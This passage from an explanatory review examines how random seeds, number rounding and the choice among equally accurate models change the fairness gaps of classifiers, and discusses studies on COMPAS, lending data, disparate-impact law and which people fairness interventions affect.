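Cruder rounding can change whether a model passes a fairness audit. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger language model with 8-bit numbers, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and its demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's limit of 5. But the 8-bit version also rounds the weights, and it failed the same test when they adjusted it to classify 45% of people as employed, like the original.

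Training can turn tiny rounding differences into large ones because each step starts from the result of the previous one. A finished model makes each person's prediction separately, so rounding differences don't build up from one prediction to the next. Someone who gets a different fairness gap from the same saved model should check the test data and the number format before attributing the difference to chance.

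### Seeds and language models

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a task, and chance affects both stages. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds. They used each copy to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested these systems on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender associations for the occupations and the actual share of men and women in them.

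All 25 copies had an accuracy of about 62.6%, but their bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers then continued pretraining each copy on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The scores now ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so someone who compared one original copy with the altered version of another could easily have concluded that the intervention increased bias. Comparing each copy with its own altered version showed an average reduction of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

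Some of this variation comes from the tests rather than from real differences in bias. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that accuracy was mostly stable but gender-bias scores varied widely. The paper attributes this to unreliable tests, some of which are small or contain poor questions. The models also disagreed on many individual answers, with agreement between seeds of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

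In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tried to separate test noise from training noise. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model based on a language model six times from the same starting weights, with a different seed each time. When they enlarged a test set of English accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank to a ninth, but the spread between seeds barely changed.

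One speech recognition study compared the effect of the random seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. For ethnicity, it divided the gap in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in this normalized gap, and compression for 8%. For gender and age, however, compression accounted for about 90% and the seed for less than 10%. The importance of chance can therefore depend on which groups are compared, even within one experiment.

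Ordinary validation on speech similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' error rates there were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the familiar speech did worst. Part of the variation in fairness was therefore variation in accuracy. Overall error explained 96% of the variance between seeds in the accent measure, but only 19% in the normalized gap between ethnic groups.

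Accuracy can also vary when developers fine-tune text models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.83 over five seeds (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points).

More varied training data can reduce the effect of the seed. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training speech from 460 to 960 hours and included harder recordings, the seed mattered more than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

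Some systems hardly vary between seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama language model with three seeds on each of two datasets. The measure of how fine-tuning shifted bias had a standard deviation of only 0.003, but it uses the model's internal representations, so the model's predictions could have varied more. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a method that corrects predictions from a vendor's early warning system. Over 20 seeds, the results by gender and residency did not change, and the results by age changed only for the 778 people of unknown age, the smallest group.

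Models with a single best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, should come out the same each time they are retrained on the same data, if training runs to completion. Their fairness gap can still depend on which people are in the training data, and developers can measure how much it varies by retraining on random resamples of that data.

### Comparing an intervention with the baseline's spread

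Retraining the baseline gives a yardstick for judging an intervention:

1. Choose the fairness measure and the test set before looking at any results.
2. Train the baseline at least five times with different seeds, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Record the fairness gap and the accuracy each time.
3. Calculate the standard deviation σ of the baseline's gaps.
4. Train the model with the intervention using the same seeds, and check that its accuracy is similar.
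5. Compare the average change in the gap with the variation between runs.

If two models have each been trained only once, their fairness gaps need to differ by more than about 2.77σ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across retraining runs. This is because the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and 95% of such differences are within 1.96 times that. For Ginjala and colleagues' ethnicity measure, σ was 0.108, so two single runs had to differ by 0.30. For Wang and colleagues' networks on the Law School dataset, the threshold was 7.6 points in MUD.

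Here is an invented example. A lender trains its baseline and a fairness intervention with the same five seeds, and gets these demographic parity gaps in percentage points:

| Seed | Baseline | With intervention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The baseline's fairness gap has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across retrained models, so two single runs would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to stand out from retraining variation. If the lender had trained each model only once, it might have seen the gap fall by 7 points (from 15 to 8) or rise by 2 (from 9 to 11), depending on the seeds.

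Using all ten runs gives the lender better evidence. If the lender ignores which runs shared a seed, the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction in the gap is −0.1 to 6.1 points, which just includes zero. Comparing runs that share a seed narrows the interval to 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the intervention probably helps. This pairing works best when a shared seed moves both models' gaps in the same direction, as it does in these invented figures.

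Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A figure from another study is a poor substitute, because the spread varies so much between tasks, measures and amounts of training data.

The interval in the example also treats the test set as fixed, although a different sample of applicants would give different gaps. Sellam and colleagues account for both kinds of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the seeds and the test cases, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. They used this method to test whether swapping pronouns throughout pretraining reduced bias more than swapping them only during a short additional period at the end. The p-value was 0.005 when they accounted only for the seeds, 0.053 when they accounted only for the test cases,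 and 0.132 when they accounted for both, which is too high to conclude that swapping throughout was better.

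## How far fairness can vary at nearly equal accuracy

Retraining a model with new seeds produces only a handful of models from the Rashomon set, and they probably won't include the fairest or the least fair. To find those, researchers minimize or maximize the fairness gap while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. Such searches have found large differences in fairness between models with nearly equal accuracy. In data on German loan applicants, giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy was enough to remove the gap in predictions between women and men.

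The earlier limits give a rough ceiling on how much the demographic parity gap can change within the Rashomon set. The disagreement rate d is at most 2L(h₀) + ε, and the gap can change by at most d / p_min. If the reference model is wrong on 15% of cases, ε is 1% and the two groups are equally large, the gap can change by at most 0.31 / 0.5, or 62 percentage points. That ceiling is too high to be of much use, so researchers have to search for the smallest and largest gaps in each dataset.

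### Making the gap the objective

Coston and colleagues distinguish two problems. An auditor wants to know the range of gaps that good models can have, and therefore solves

minimize (or maximize) gap(f) subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) · loss(benchmark)

where δ is the tolerated increase in loss, as a share of the benchmark's loss. The gap has a sign here, so it is negative if the group that usually has the higher average prediction has the lower one. A developer who wants to replace the benchmark instead minimizes the absolute value of the gap under the same limit.

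Their algorithm, FaiRS, puts a price λ on exceeding the limit and works with a single expression:

gap(f) + λ · (loss(f) − limit)

The algorithm first finds the model that minimizes this expression for the current λ, which amounts to an ordinary classification problem with weighted cases. It then raises λ if the model's loss is above the limit, lowers it if the loss is below, and repeats. The result is a mixture of the models found along the way, from which a lender would pick one at random for each applicant. A final step cuts the mixture to at most two models. For suitable model classes, such as ridge regression, Coston and colleagues prove that the mixture's gap in the whole population is close to the smallest possible. The guarantee has a separate error term for each group, so it is weaker if one group is small.

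The researchers tested the method on COMPAS risk score data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is proprietary and uses up to 137 variables, so they searched a much simpler class, logistic regressions that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offenses. They allowed up to 1% more training loss than COMPAS had. The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black than for white defendants in the test data, in percentage points.

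| | Smallest gap found | Largest gap found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Defendants who did not | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

On all three measures, COMPAS had a larger gap than the least fair of the simple models with comparable loss. Coston and colleagues conclude that COMPAS fails a test of business necessity. They add that the gaps in the last two rows may be impossible to eliminate without making predictions worse.

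That second conclusion is doubtful because the three minimums are incompatible. If Black defendants scored at least 4 points higher than white defendants in every good model, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, their overall average would be higher too. This is because they had the higher recorded rate of reoffending, and any useful model gives reoffenders higher scores. Yet the first row lists a good model in which their average was 6 points lower. Either that figure is wrong (+6.0 would fit) or the search missed models with smaller gaps in the other two rows. The finding about COMPAS is unaffected because it depends on the maximums.

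A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it makes the loan. Coston and colleagues train a model of default on the funded loans and use its predictions in place of the missing outcomes for unfunded applicants. This works if, among applicants with the same recorded information, the decision to fund a loan is unrelated to whether the applicant would default.

The researchers tested FaiRS on 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% led to a loan. They measured the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults using models fitted to a fifth of the applications. With the missing outcomes filled in, FaiRS found models that had smaller gaps than the benchmark and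 ranked applicants by risk about as well. When the researchers looked only at funded applicants, every model's gap seemed smaller than it was. An auditor with data only on borrowers could therefore underestimate a lender's gap.

### Every possible way to label the data

FaiRS searches one class of models at a time. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) asked how far fairness could vary without that restriction. They treated each way of assigning yes or no to the N people in a dataset as a model, which gives 2ᴺ models. They called the set of sufficiently accurate models the largest possible Rashomon set.

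In a preprint of the paper, Dai and colleagues say they treat two models as identical if they make the same predictions, so a network and a copy with reordered and rescaled neurons count as one model. Their results show how predictions and fairness vary within the set, but not how much the weights vary.

Their reference is the Bayes-optimal model. It knows each person's true probability p of a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, and predicts whichever outcome is more likely. Reversing one of its predictions lowers the expected number of correct predictions by

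w = |2p − 1|

For someone with a 52% chance of repaying, the original prediction is right 52% of the time and the reversed one 48% of the time, so w is 0.04. For someone with a 90% chance, w is 0.8. If θᵢ is 1 when a model reverses the prediction for person i and 0 when it doesn't, the set is

R(ε) = { θ in {0, 1}ᴺ : (1/N) · Σ θᵢwᵢ ≤ ε }

A small ε allows many decisions to be reversed if the chances of repayment, or whatever outcome is being predicted, are close to 50% for the people affected. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups and approves 300 in group A and 250 in group B, a gap of 10 points. It then refuses 25 people in group A whose chance of repaying is 52% and approves 25 in group B whose chance is 48%. Both groups now have 275 approvals, which closes the gap. The 50 reversals reduce the expected number of correct predictions by 50 × 0.04 = 2, or 0.2 points of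 accuracy, although 5% of applicants get a different decision. If the chances had been 90% and 10%, the same reversals would have reduced accuracy by 4 points.

Finding the fairest model is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves picking the most valuable set of items within a weight allowance. Each reversal has a weight w and a value, the amount by which it narrows the gap. For demographic parity, the value depends only on a person's group. Refusing someone in the group with more approvals narrows the gap by one divided by that group's size, and approving someone in the other group narrows it by one divided by the other group's size. Reversals within a group therefore have equal value, so it is best to start with the people closest to 50%. The algorithm sorts each group by weight and tries every way of dividing the allowance between the two groups. This finds the exact optimum,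 and the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

Gaps in true or false positive rates are harder to minimize, because reversals within one group can reduce the gap by different amounts. The algorithm first makes the reversals that reduce the gap most per unit of accuracy lost. The resulting gap exceeds the smallest possible one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

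The fairest model uses the reference model's scores with a different cut-off for each group. A developer whose baseline has good scores could build it by changing only the cut-offs. The weights would stay the same, so their cosine similarity with the baseline's weights would be exactly 1 even if the gap fell to zero. The lender would need to know each applicant's group to apply the right cut-off.

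### How much accuracy it costs to close the gap

Dai and colleagues ran these searches on three datasets: Adult, which records people's income; German Credit, which records which borrowers are high risk; and Heritage Health, which records who spent time in hospital within a year. Real datasets don't contain true probabilities, so they estimated each person's probability with a logistic regression trained on other people's data.

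| | People | Groups | Accuracy of the reference model | Accuracy given up to remove the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Women and men | 73.7% | Less than 0.5 points |
| Adult | 46,443 | Women and men | 84.4% | Slightly more than 2 points |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | Older and younger than 60 | 86.2% | Less than 0.5 points |

Improving fairness probably reduces accuracy more on Adult because its groups differ more in the outcome itself. High incomes are 20 percentage points more common among men than among women in Adult. The corresponding gaps are 7.5 points in German Credit and 9 points in Heritage Health.

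In German Credit, the gap disappeared at a tolerance of 0.4 points, or about four extra expected mistakes among 1,000 people. The model that closed the gap reversed roughly 59 predictions, so it agreed with the reference model on about 94% of people. Each reversal added about 0.07 expected mistakes on average, which means that these people were typically within 3 or 4 points of a 50% chance.

### Why a typical good model is not the fairest

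A developer who considers only accuracy ends up with a more or less arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Dai and colleagues therefore sampled from the set so that every member was equally likely. Reversing predictions at random would almost never produce a member, because the vast majority of the 2ᴺ labelings are too inaccurate, so they used Gibbs sampling. This method starts from the reference model and goes through the people one by one in random order. If reversing a person's prediction would keep the model within the accuracy limit, given the other reversals at that point, the sampler reverses it with probability 1/2. Otherwise the prediction stays as it was in the reference model. They discarded the first 500 passes through the data and kept every tenth model after that, which gave 950 models for each dataset and tolerance.

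At every tolerance, the typical sampled model was much less fair than the fairest one. The theory in the paper helps explain this. In a large dataset, the share of good models that reverse a given person's prediction approaches

q(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(Cw))

where C depends on ε and on how certain the predictions are across the dataset. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 2%, C is about 6.4. About 35% of good models then reverse the prediction for someone with a 55% chance, and about 4% do so for someone with a 75% chance. Because the probability of a reversal depends only on certainty, a random good model changes approvals to refusals and refusals to approvals in both groups. Many of these changes cancel out when one calculates the gap.

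Sampling many good models and keeping the fairest can reduce unfairness. In German Credit, with a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have a gap 46% smaller than the reference model's. In Heritage Health, random sampling achieved little. Dataset size probably explains much of this difference. If reversals are independent, the gap varies between random models with a standard deviation of roughly 2 points among the 1,000 people in German Credit, but only about 0.1 points among the 184,308 in Heritage Health. A developer could draw thousands of Heritage Health models without finding one whose gap is far from the average.

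Dai and colleagues also sampled models in a way closer to ordinary practice. They trained 1,000 logistic regressions for each dataset and tolerance, varying the solver, the penalty on large weights and the number of cross-validation folds, and kept those within the accuracy limit. In Heritage Health, this reduced the gap more than sampling from all possible labelings did. They leave the reason to future work. Retraining with new seeds also favors some good models over others, so the spread between seeds doesn't show how fair a good model could be.

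### How the set grows with the tolerance

For a large dataset, the number of models in the largest possible Rashomon set is approximately B(ε)ᴺ. The base B is 1 when ε is zero, since only the reference model qualifies, and rises to 2 when ε is so large that every labeling qualifies. If certainty is spread evenly and ε is small,

B(ε) ≈ exp(π · √(ε/3))

At a tolerance of 2 points, this gives a base of 1.29. Dai and colleagues calculated 1.32 for German Credit, 1.22 for Adult and 1.17 for Heritage Health. The base is lower where the reference model is more certain, because each reversal then uses more of the tolerance. In German Credit, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹.

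Because of this rapid growth, nearly all the models lie at the edge of the set. By the formula above, with 1,000 people, the models within 2 points of the reference outnumber those within 1.9 points by roughly 600 to 1. Dai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the average accuracy in the set converges to the reference model's accuracy minus ε, if ε is less than half the average w. They advise companies to set the tolerance to the largest loss of accuracy they can accept, and to expect that the model they find may lose that much.

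This advice applies better to a search of all labelings than to a search of one model class. On average, the sampled logistic regressions used only about 40% of the permitted loss in German Credit, 15% in Adult and 2% in Heritage Health. A company that tunes ordinary models may find many that lose almost no accuracy, but they will cover only a small part of the range of fairness.

### Hard problems and new data

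Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas are less optimistic about such searches. According to Dai and colleagues, the three proved in a 2024 paper on less discriminatory algorithms that finding the fairest model of a given accuracy is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. They also identified limits on how fair a good model can be, and warned that a model that looks fairer in a search may not be fairer on new data.

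The hardness result and the fast algorithm are compatible because a problem that is hard in general can be easy in special cases. Demographic parity between two groups is easy in Dai and colleagues' setting because there are only two values to weigh against the costs. For error rates, their fast method finds a nearly optimal model. Laufer and colleagues also show that a slower method can approximate the optimum in their version of the problem, with running time that grows with the cube of N. A lender that wants a much smaller gap has little need for the exact minimum, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle.

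Failure on new data is the more serious concern. Dai and colleagues point out that their method produces two cut-offs that a lender can apply to people outside the original dataset. They split the Adult data into three parts, using one to estimate the probabilities, another to set the cut-offs and the third to measure the gaps, and repeated this for all six ways of assigning the parts to these roles. For demographic parity and false positive rates, the curves relating the gap to the tolerance typically differed by less than 0.8 points from one another and from the original results. The curves for true positive rates differed more because relatively few people count toward them. All three parts came from the same dataset, so the test doesn't cover distribution shift.

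Another weakness is that the method judges accuracy against estimated probabilities instead of actual outcomes. When Dai and colleagues estimated the probabilities with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, their main results changed little. But none of the logistic regressions they sampled for German Credit then counted as good models, even though logistic regression had predicted the actual outcomes better than XGBoost (73.7% against 69.4%). A model can therefore be left out of the set of good models because it disagrees with a poor estimate. The researchers warn that without enough labeled data to fit a good reference model, the set and the fairer models in it may be useless.

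### What simple models can achieve

A company usually has to choose from a class of models that it can explain and maintain. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) studied this case in fair lending. According to Dai and colleagues, Gillis and colleagues described what a practical search would involve and developed an algorithm that looks for the least discriminatory linear model.

In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with two other model classes, scoring systems and decision diagrams. A scoring system adds up whole-number points for facts about a person and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. They write the search as a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record whether the model misclassifies each person. A solver then finds the model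 with the smallest or largest gap and proves that no other model in the class has a more extreme one.

They criticize both earlier methods. Coston and colleagues measure performance with a smooth loss, which is easier to optimize than a count of mistakes. Some models that make few mistakes exceed the limit on the smooth loss, so the search misses them and underestimates the range of fairness. Dai and colleagues' bounds hold for any class of models but can be arbitrarily loose, because a given class may contain no model that produces the required labels.

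The table shows the smallest and largest demographic parity gaps that Langlade and colleagues found when predicting which credit card customers in Taiwan would default. Negative values mean models predicted default more often for women than for men. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over five samples of 500 customers.

| Tolerance | Scoring systems, up to 15 coefficients | Scoring systems, up to 9 coefficients | Decision diagrams, up to 7 nodes |
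|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to 5.9 | No such model | −27.9 to 19.3 |
| 5% | −18.5 to 7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 | −28.0 to 20.0 |
| 10% | −21.5 to 12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 | −31.0 to 22.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to 13.7 | −17.6 to 5.3 | −33.0 to 24.4 |

Each tolerance is a share of the difference in error between the best model in the class and a trivial one that gives everyone the most common label, not a percentage of accuracy. If the best model were wrong about 15% of people and the trivial one about 22%, a tolerance of 20% would allow only 1.4 extra percentage points of error. Even at the strictest tolerance, the fairness gaps spanned about 22 points among the larger scoring systems and 47 points among the decision diagrams.

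Simpler models leave less room for fairness. With at most nine coefficients and a tolerance of 10% or less, the average range of gaps lies entirely below zero. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for such models in this dataset, but their own figures contradict this. At a tolerance of 10%, the largest achievable gap averaged −0.9 points over the five samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8. Five numbers can't vary that much around −0.9 unless at least one is well above zero, so in at least one sample, some scoring system of this size did not predict default more often for women.

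The ranges also describe only the people whose data the researchers used to fit the models. A flexible model can fit the quirks of 500 people in many ways, and some of the variety in fairness would probably disappear in a larger population. The ranges narrowed when the researchers used more data. In the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of 20% and samples of 500, some scoring systems with more than six coefficients had a true positive rate at least as high for other defendants as for African-Americans. With 4,000 people, every scoring system within the tolerance had a higher rate for African-Americans. The minimum gap in a small sample may therefore make a fair model look easier to achieve than it is.

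These researchers agree that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in fairness, and that developers should deliberately look for a fair one. They disagree on whether the gap between groups can reach zero, largely because they allow different kinds of models. Dai and colleagues allow a separate cut-off for each group, and could close the gap in all three of their datasets. Langlade and colleagues use small scoring systems that apply the same points to everyone. In the COMPAS data, the systems with only five coefficients always predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average.

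### A search in a working prison system

Singh and Castillo adapted Langlade and colleagues' program to more than two groups for their study of the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex and nationality, and sought to reduce the largest difference in false positive or false negative rates between any two groups. Comparing every pair would require many constraints, so the program tracks only the highest and lowest rates. With a tolerance of 1%, the search found scoring systems whose largest difference on the test data was 5 points or less. The solver did not finish within its two-hour limit, so fairer models may exist.

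Most of the large improvement over the existing tool, RisCanvi, came before the fairness search began. On the test data, RisCanvi had differences of 15 points in false negative rates and 7.5 points in false positive rates, and it missed 84% of the people who reoffended. Scoring systems that the researchers trained for accuracy alone, on a much larger dataset with more reliable labels, had average differences of only 5.9 and 2.5 points.

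The same accuracy-trained systems had looked very unfair on the training data, where the difference in false positive rates averaged 30.1 points. The test data came from people released in 2019, whereas everyone in the training data who had not reoffended was released between 2010 and 2014. A search can only use the gaps in the training data, which here poorly predicted the gaps a few years later. Laufer and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, although here the new data made the models look fairer.

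### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

These results matter for the US doctrine of disparate impact, which applies to credit, housing and employment. A company may defend its model as a business necessity by arguing that it is the most accurate one available. A plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, and each of the searches described above is a way to find one. Dai and colleagues cite an argument by Emily Black, one of their co-authors, and others that companies should have to look for such models themselves, since equally accurate ones often exist. Dai and colleagues present this duty as one possible reading of the law, while Langlade and colleagues go further and write that the search "is becoming a legal requirement".

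Legal scholars also disagree about whether a company may use race or sex to reduce a disparity. If it may not, the separate cut-offs that closed the gap in Dai and colleagues' experiments could be unlawful, and the company might have to train many models without group information and then pick the fairest. The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, and Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025, Dai and colleagues argued that the order had not changed the written law and that companies could still be held liable.

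## How many people, and which, a fairness intervention affects

Two fairness interventions can reach the same fairness gap and the same accuracy by changing the decisions of different people. To find out whom an intervention affects, a researcher can list everyone to whom the baseline f and the fairness-trained model g give different labels:

Δ_g = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) }

The disagreement rate is the share of people in the test set whose predicted labels change under a fairness intervention. VFair, for instance, changed about 3% to 5% of its baseline's labels. If a researcher knows whose labels each of two interventions changed, the overlap between the two groups shows whether the interventions affect the same people.

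### Five methods with few people in common

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared these sets for several interventions. They trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, a bank's marketing records and records of credit card defaults. They then applied five methods that aim for demographic parity:

- Learning fair representations (LFR) transforms the training data to remove information about people's group.
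- Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network that tries to guess each person's group from the predictions.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data and mixes them, much as Coston and colleagues' algorithm does.
- Reject option classification (ROC) reverses labels that the baseline was unsure of.
- Threshold optimization (TO) gives each group its own cut-off score.

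The researchers tuned the demographic parity methods toward similar accuracy and fairness. They then counted the people whose label every method changed and divided by the number whose label at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9% on all five datasets, both for these methods and for methods that aim for equalized odds. On the credit card data, it was below 2% for the demographic parity methods.

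Part of this result follows from how many labels each method changed. On the credit card data, ROC changed 0.42% of labels and EGR changed 18.41%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3% even if every method had changed the labels of everyone ROC affected. On Adult, the set sizes allowed an overlap of up to about 45%, so the low overlap there reflects real differences in whom the methods affected.

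The models were also less alike than the comparison suggests. Krco and colleagues measured demographic parity with the p%-rule, which divides the lower group's approval rate by the higher group's, giving 58% for the bank with approval rates of 36% and 62%. On Adult, four of the methods raised this ratio from 36% to between 90% and 93%, but their accuracy ranged from 77.0% for EGR to 83.2% for adversarial debiasing. A comparison without EGR would be more informative.

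The same method can affect different people each time a developer runs it. The table shows how many labels each method changed on the Adult dataset over ten runs, and the share of men and women for whom the models predicted a high income. The paper's table of these shares leaves out EGR and TO.

| | Labels changed, average | Labels changed in every run | Men, high income | Women, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
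| Baseline | | | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| LFR | 11.66% | 2.40% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| EGR | 18.89% | 0.06% | | |
| ROC | 11.17% | 11.17% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| TO | 8.57% | 8.49% | | |

Adversarial debiasing changed 11.55% of labels in an average run, but only 4.15% of labels changed in all ten runs. Almost two-thirds of the people affected in a typical run would therefore have kept the baseline's label in at least one other run. The 4.15% is still far more than chance would produce, because practically nobody would have been affected in all ten runs if each run had picked people at random.

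ROC is deterministic and Krco and colleagues kept the baseline fixed, so ROC changed the same people's labels every time. If they had retrained the baseline with a new seed, ROC would have started from different scores and probably changed other people's labels.

The paper gives no figure for how many labels change when a developer retrains the ordinary network without any fairness method. Adversarial debiasing and LFR both train a new network, so some of their 11% to 12% probably comes from retraining alone.

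The paper also reports that ROC changed 47.66% of labels in the Dutch census, which can't be right. The baseline misclassified 17.06% of people and the ROC model misclassified 25.06%, so the two could disagree on at most 42.12%.

### How few changes would be enough

The earlier limit on how far changed labels can move a gap also gives the smallest number of changes that can close one. Closing a demographic parity gap takes at least

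d = gap × p_min

where p_min is the smaller group's share of the people. On Adult the baseline's gap was 19.1 points, and women make up about a third of the dataset, so a method has to change at least 6% or so of all labels. It can get by with that few only if it leaves the men's labels alone and predicts a high income for more women. Lowering the men's rate to the women's instead takes about twice as many changes, because there are twice as many men.

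TO came closest to this minimum, with 8.57%. Krco and colleagues found that adjusting an existing model's outputs generally changed fewer labels than training a new model.

### Who gains and who loses

Krco and colleagues combine their measurements in a framework called FRAME, which has five dimensions: impact size (the share of labels that changed), change direction (whether people gained or lost), decision rates (how many people the new model approves), affected subpopulations (what kinds of people the changes affected) and neglected subpopulations (who still faces a gap). The researchers want developers to know what they are choosing, and don't treat any answer as the correct one.

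ROC and LFR nearly closed the gap between men's and women's positive decision rates on Adult, but in very different ways. ROC lowered the men's rate from 27.9% to 9.3% and left the women's at 8.8%, so women had no net gain. Critics call this levelling down. LFR roughly doubled the women's rate, to 17.9%, and lowered the men's to about the same level. The two models had similar accuracy and p%-rule scores, but a bank using the ROC model would approve about half as many people as one using the LFR model.

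Some of the changes, taken alone, widen the gap between women and men. More than 37% of EGR's changes on Adult, and 15% of LFR's, took a favorable label from a woman or gave one to a man. Krco and colleagues suggest that such changes may be side effects of larger adjustments that keep accuracy high.

The researchers looked for the variables that best separated the people affected by one method from those affected by another. The women whose labels LFR changed differed from those whose labels adversarial debiasing changed in marital status and education. For men, the groups affected by LFR and ROC differed mainly in country of origin and capital gains. But when the researchers retrained the models, other variables separated the groups best, so a developer can't say in advance that a given method will mostly affect, for example, married women.

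Young people benefited least. The researchers split the Adult dataset into ten age groups and calculated the p%-rule in each. Among people under 26, it was below 50% for nearly every method, although it was above 90% for the whole population. A model can satisfy demographic parity overall while young women remain less than half as likely as young men to get the favorable label.

### Reordering people within a group

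A fairness intervention can also change who comes before whom within the same group. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The researchers trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven fairness methods with their default settings and compared the scores before and after.

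On Adult, adversarial debiasing gave a tau of 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, so about one pair of people in ten swapped order. LFR gave 0.00 and 0.03, so the new order within each group was almost unrelated to the old one. On law student data, the meta fair classifier nearly reversed the ranking, with a tau of −0.76, and its accuracy fell to 22%.

These extreme results are better evidence about untuned methods than about fairness. LFR achieved near-parity on Adult by predicting a high income for only 0.5% of people, and on COMPAS it widened the approval gap from 38 to 87 points. The moderate values are more informative, but they too lack a comparison with ordinary retraining. Disparate impact remover adjusts the data in a way that should preserve the order within each group, yet on Adult it produced a tau of 0.73 among women and 0.76 among men. Training a new network may account for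 part of this reordering.

The study also shows that you can't tell much from a method's name about who will be made worse off. In Krco and colleagues' experiment, ROC equalized the groups in Adult by lowering the men's rate of high-income predictions. In the implementation that Goethals and colleagues used, ROC raised the overall share of people predicted to have a high income from 24.7% to 39.3%.

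Goethals and colleagues think reordering can be justified, but they prove that it makes sense only if the original scores are biased within a group as well as between groups. Suppose men and women with the same education deserve the same score, but the model scores every woman 10% lower. The women are still in the right order, so a cut-off of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women removes the bias completely. If the model instead underrated only women with children, they would be too low in the women's ranking, and no single cut-off for women could correct that.

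Most fairness methods make no assumption about bias within groups, yet many of them reorder people. When there is no such bias, Goethals and colleagues recommend adjusting the cut-offs and keeping the original ranking unless a new method improves it.

### Fairness interventions that make decisions less predictable

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. They trained ten baseline models with different random seeds, applied the same intervention to each and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten resulting models. They repeated this with random forests, gradient boosting and logistic regression, on Adult and two education datasets.

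In one experiment, random forests predicted how well students would do. The ten baseline models mostly agreed. After an intervention that reduced the gaps in error rates but slightly lowered accuracy, predictions remained consistent for about half of the students. For another 20%, predictions were split almost evenly, and the outcome depended on the random seed.

On exam results from 50,000 Brazilian students, two of the fairness interventions, ROC and a reduction method of the same kind as EGR, made scores more stable for half of the students and much less stable for the rest. The averages did not show this difference. The interventions cut average odds from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

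Some interventions output only 0 or 1, which exaggerates small differences. For example, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1. The conference version, *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, therefore also compares the fair models with baselines whose scores were rounded to 0 or 1. Many people whose rounded baseline scores never varied had scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 under the fair models, so rounding explains only part of the increase.

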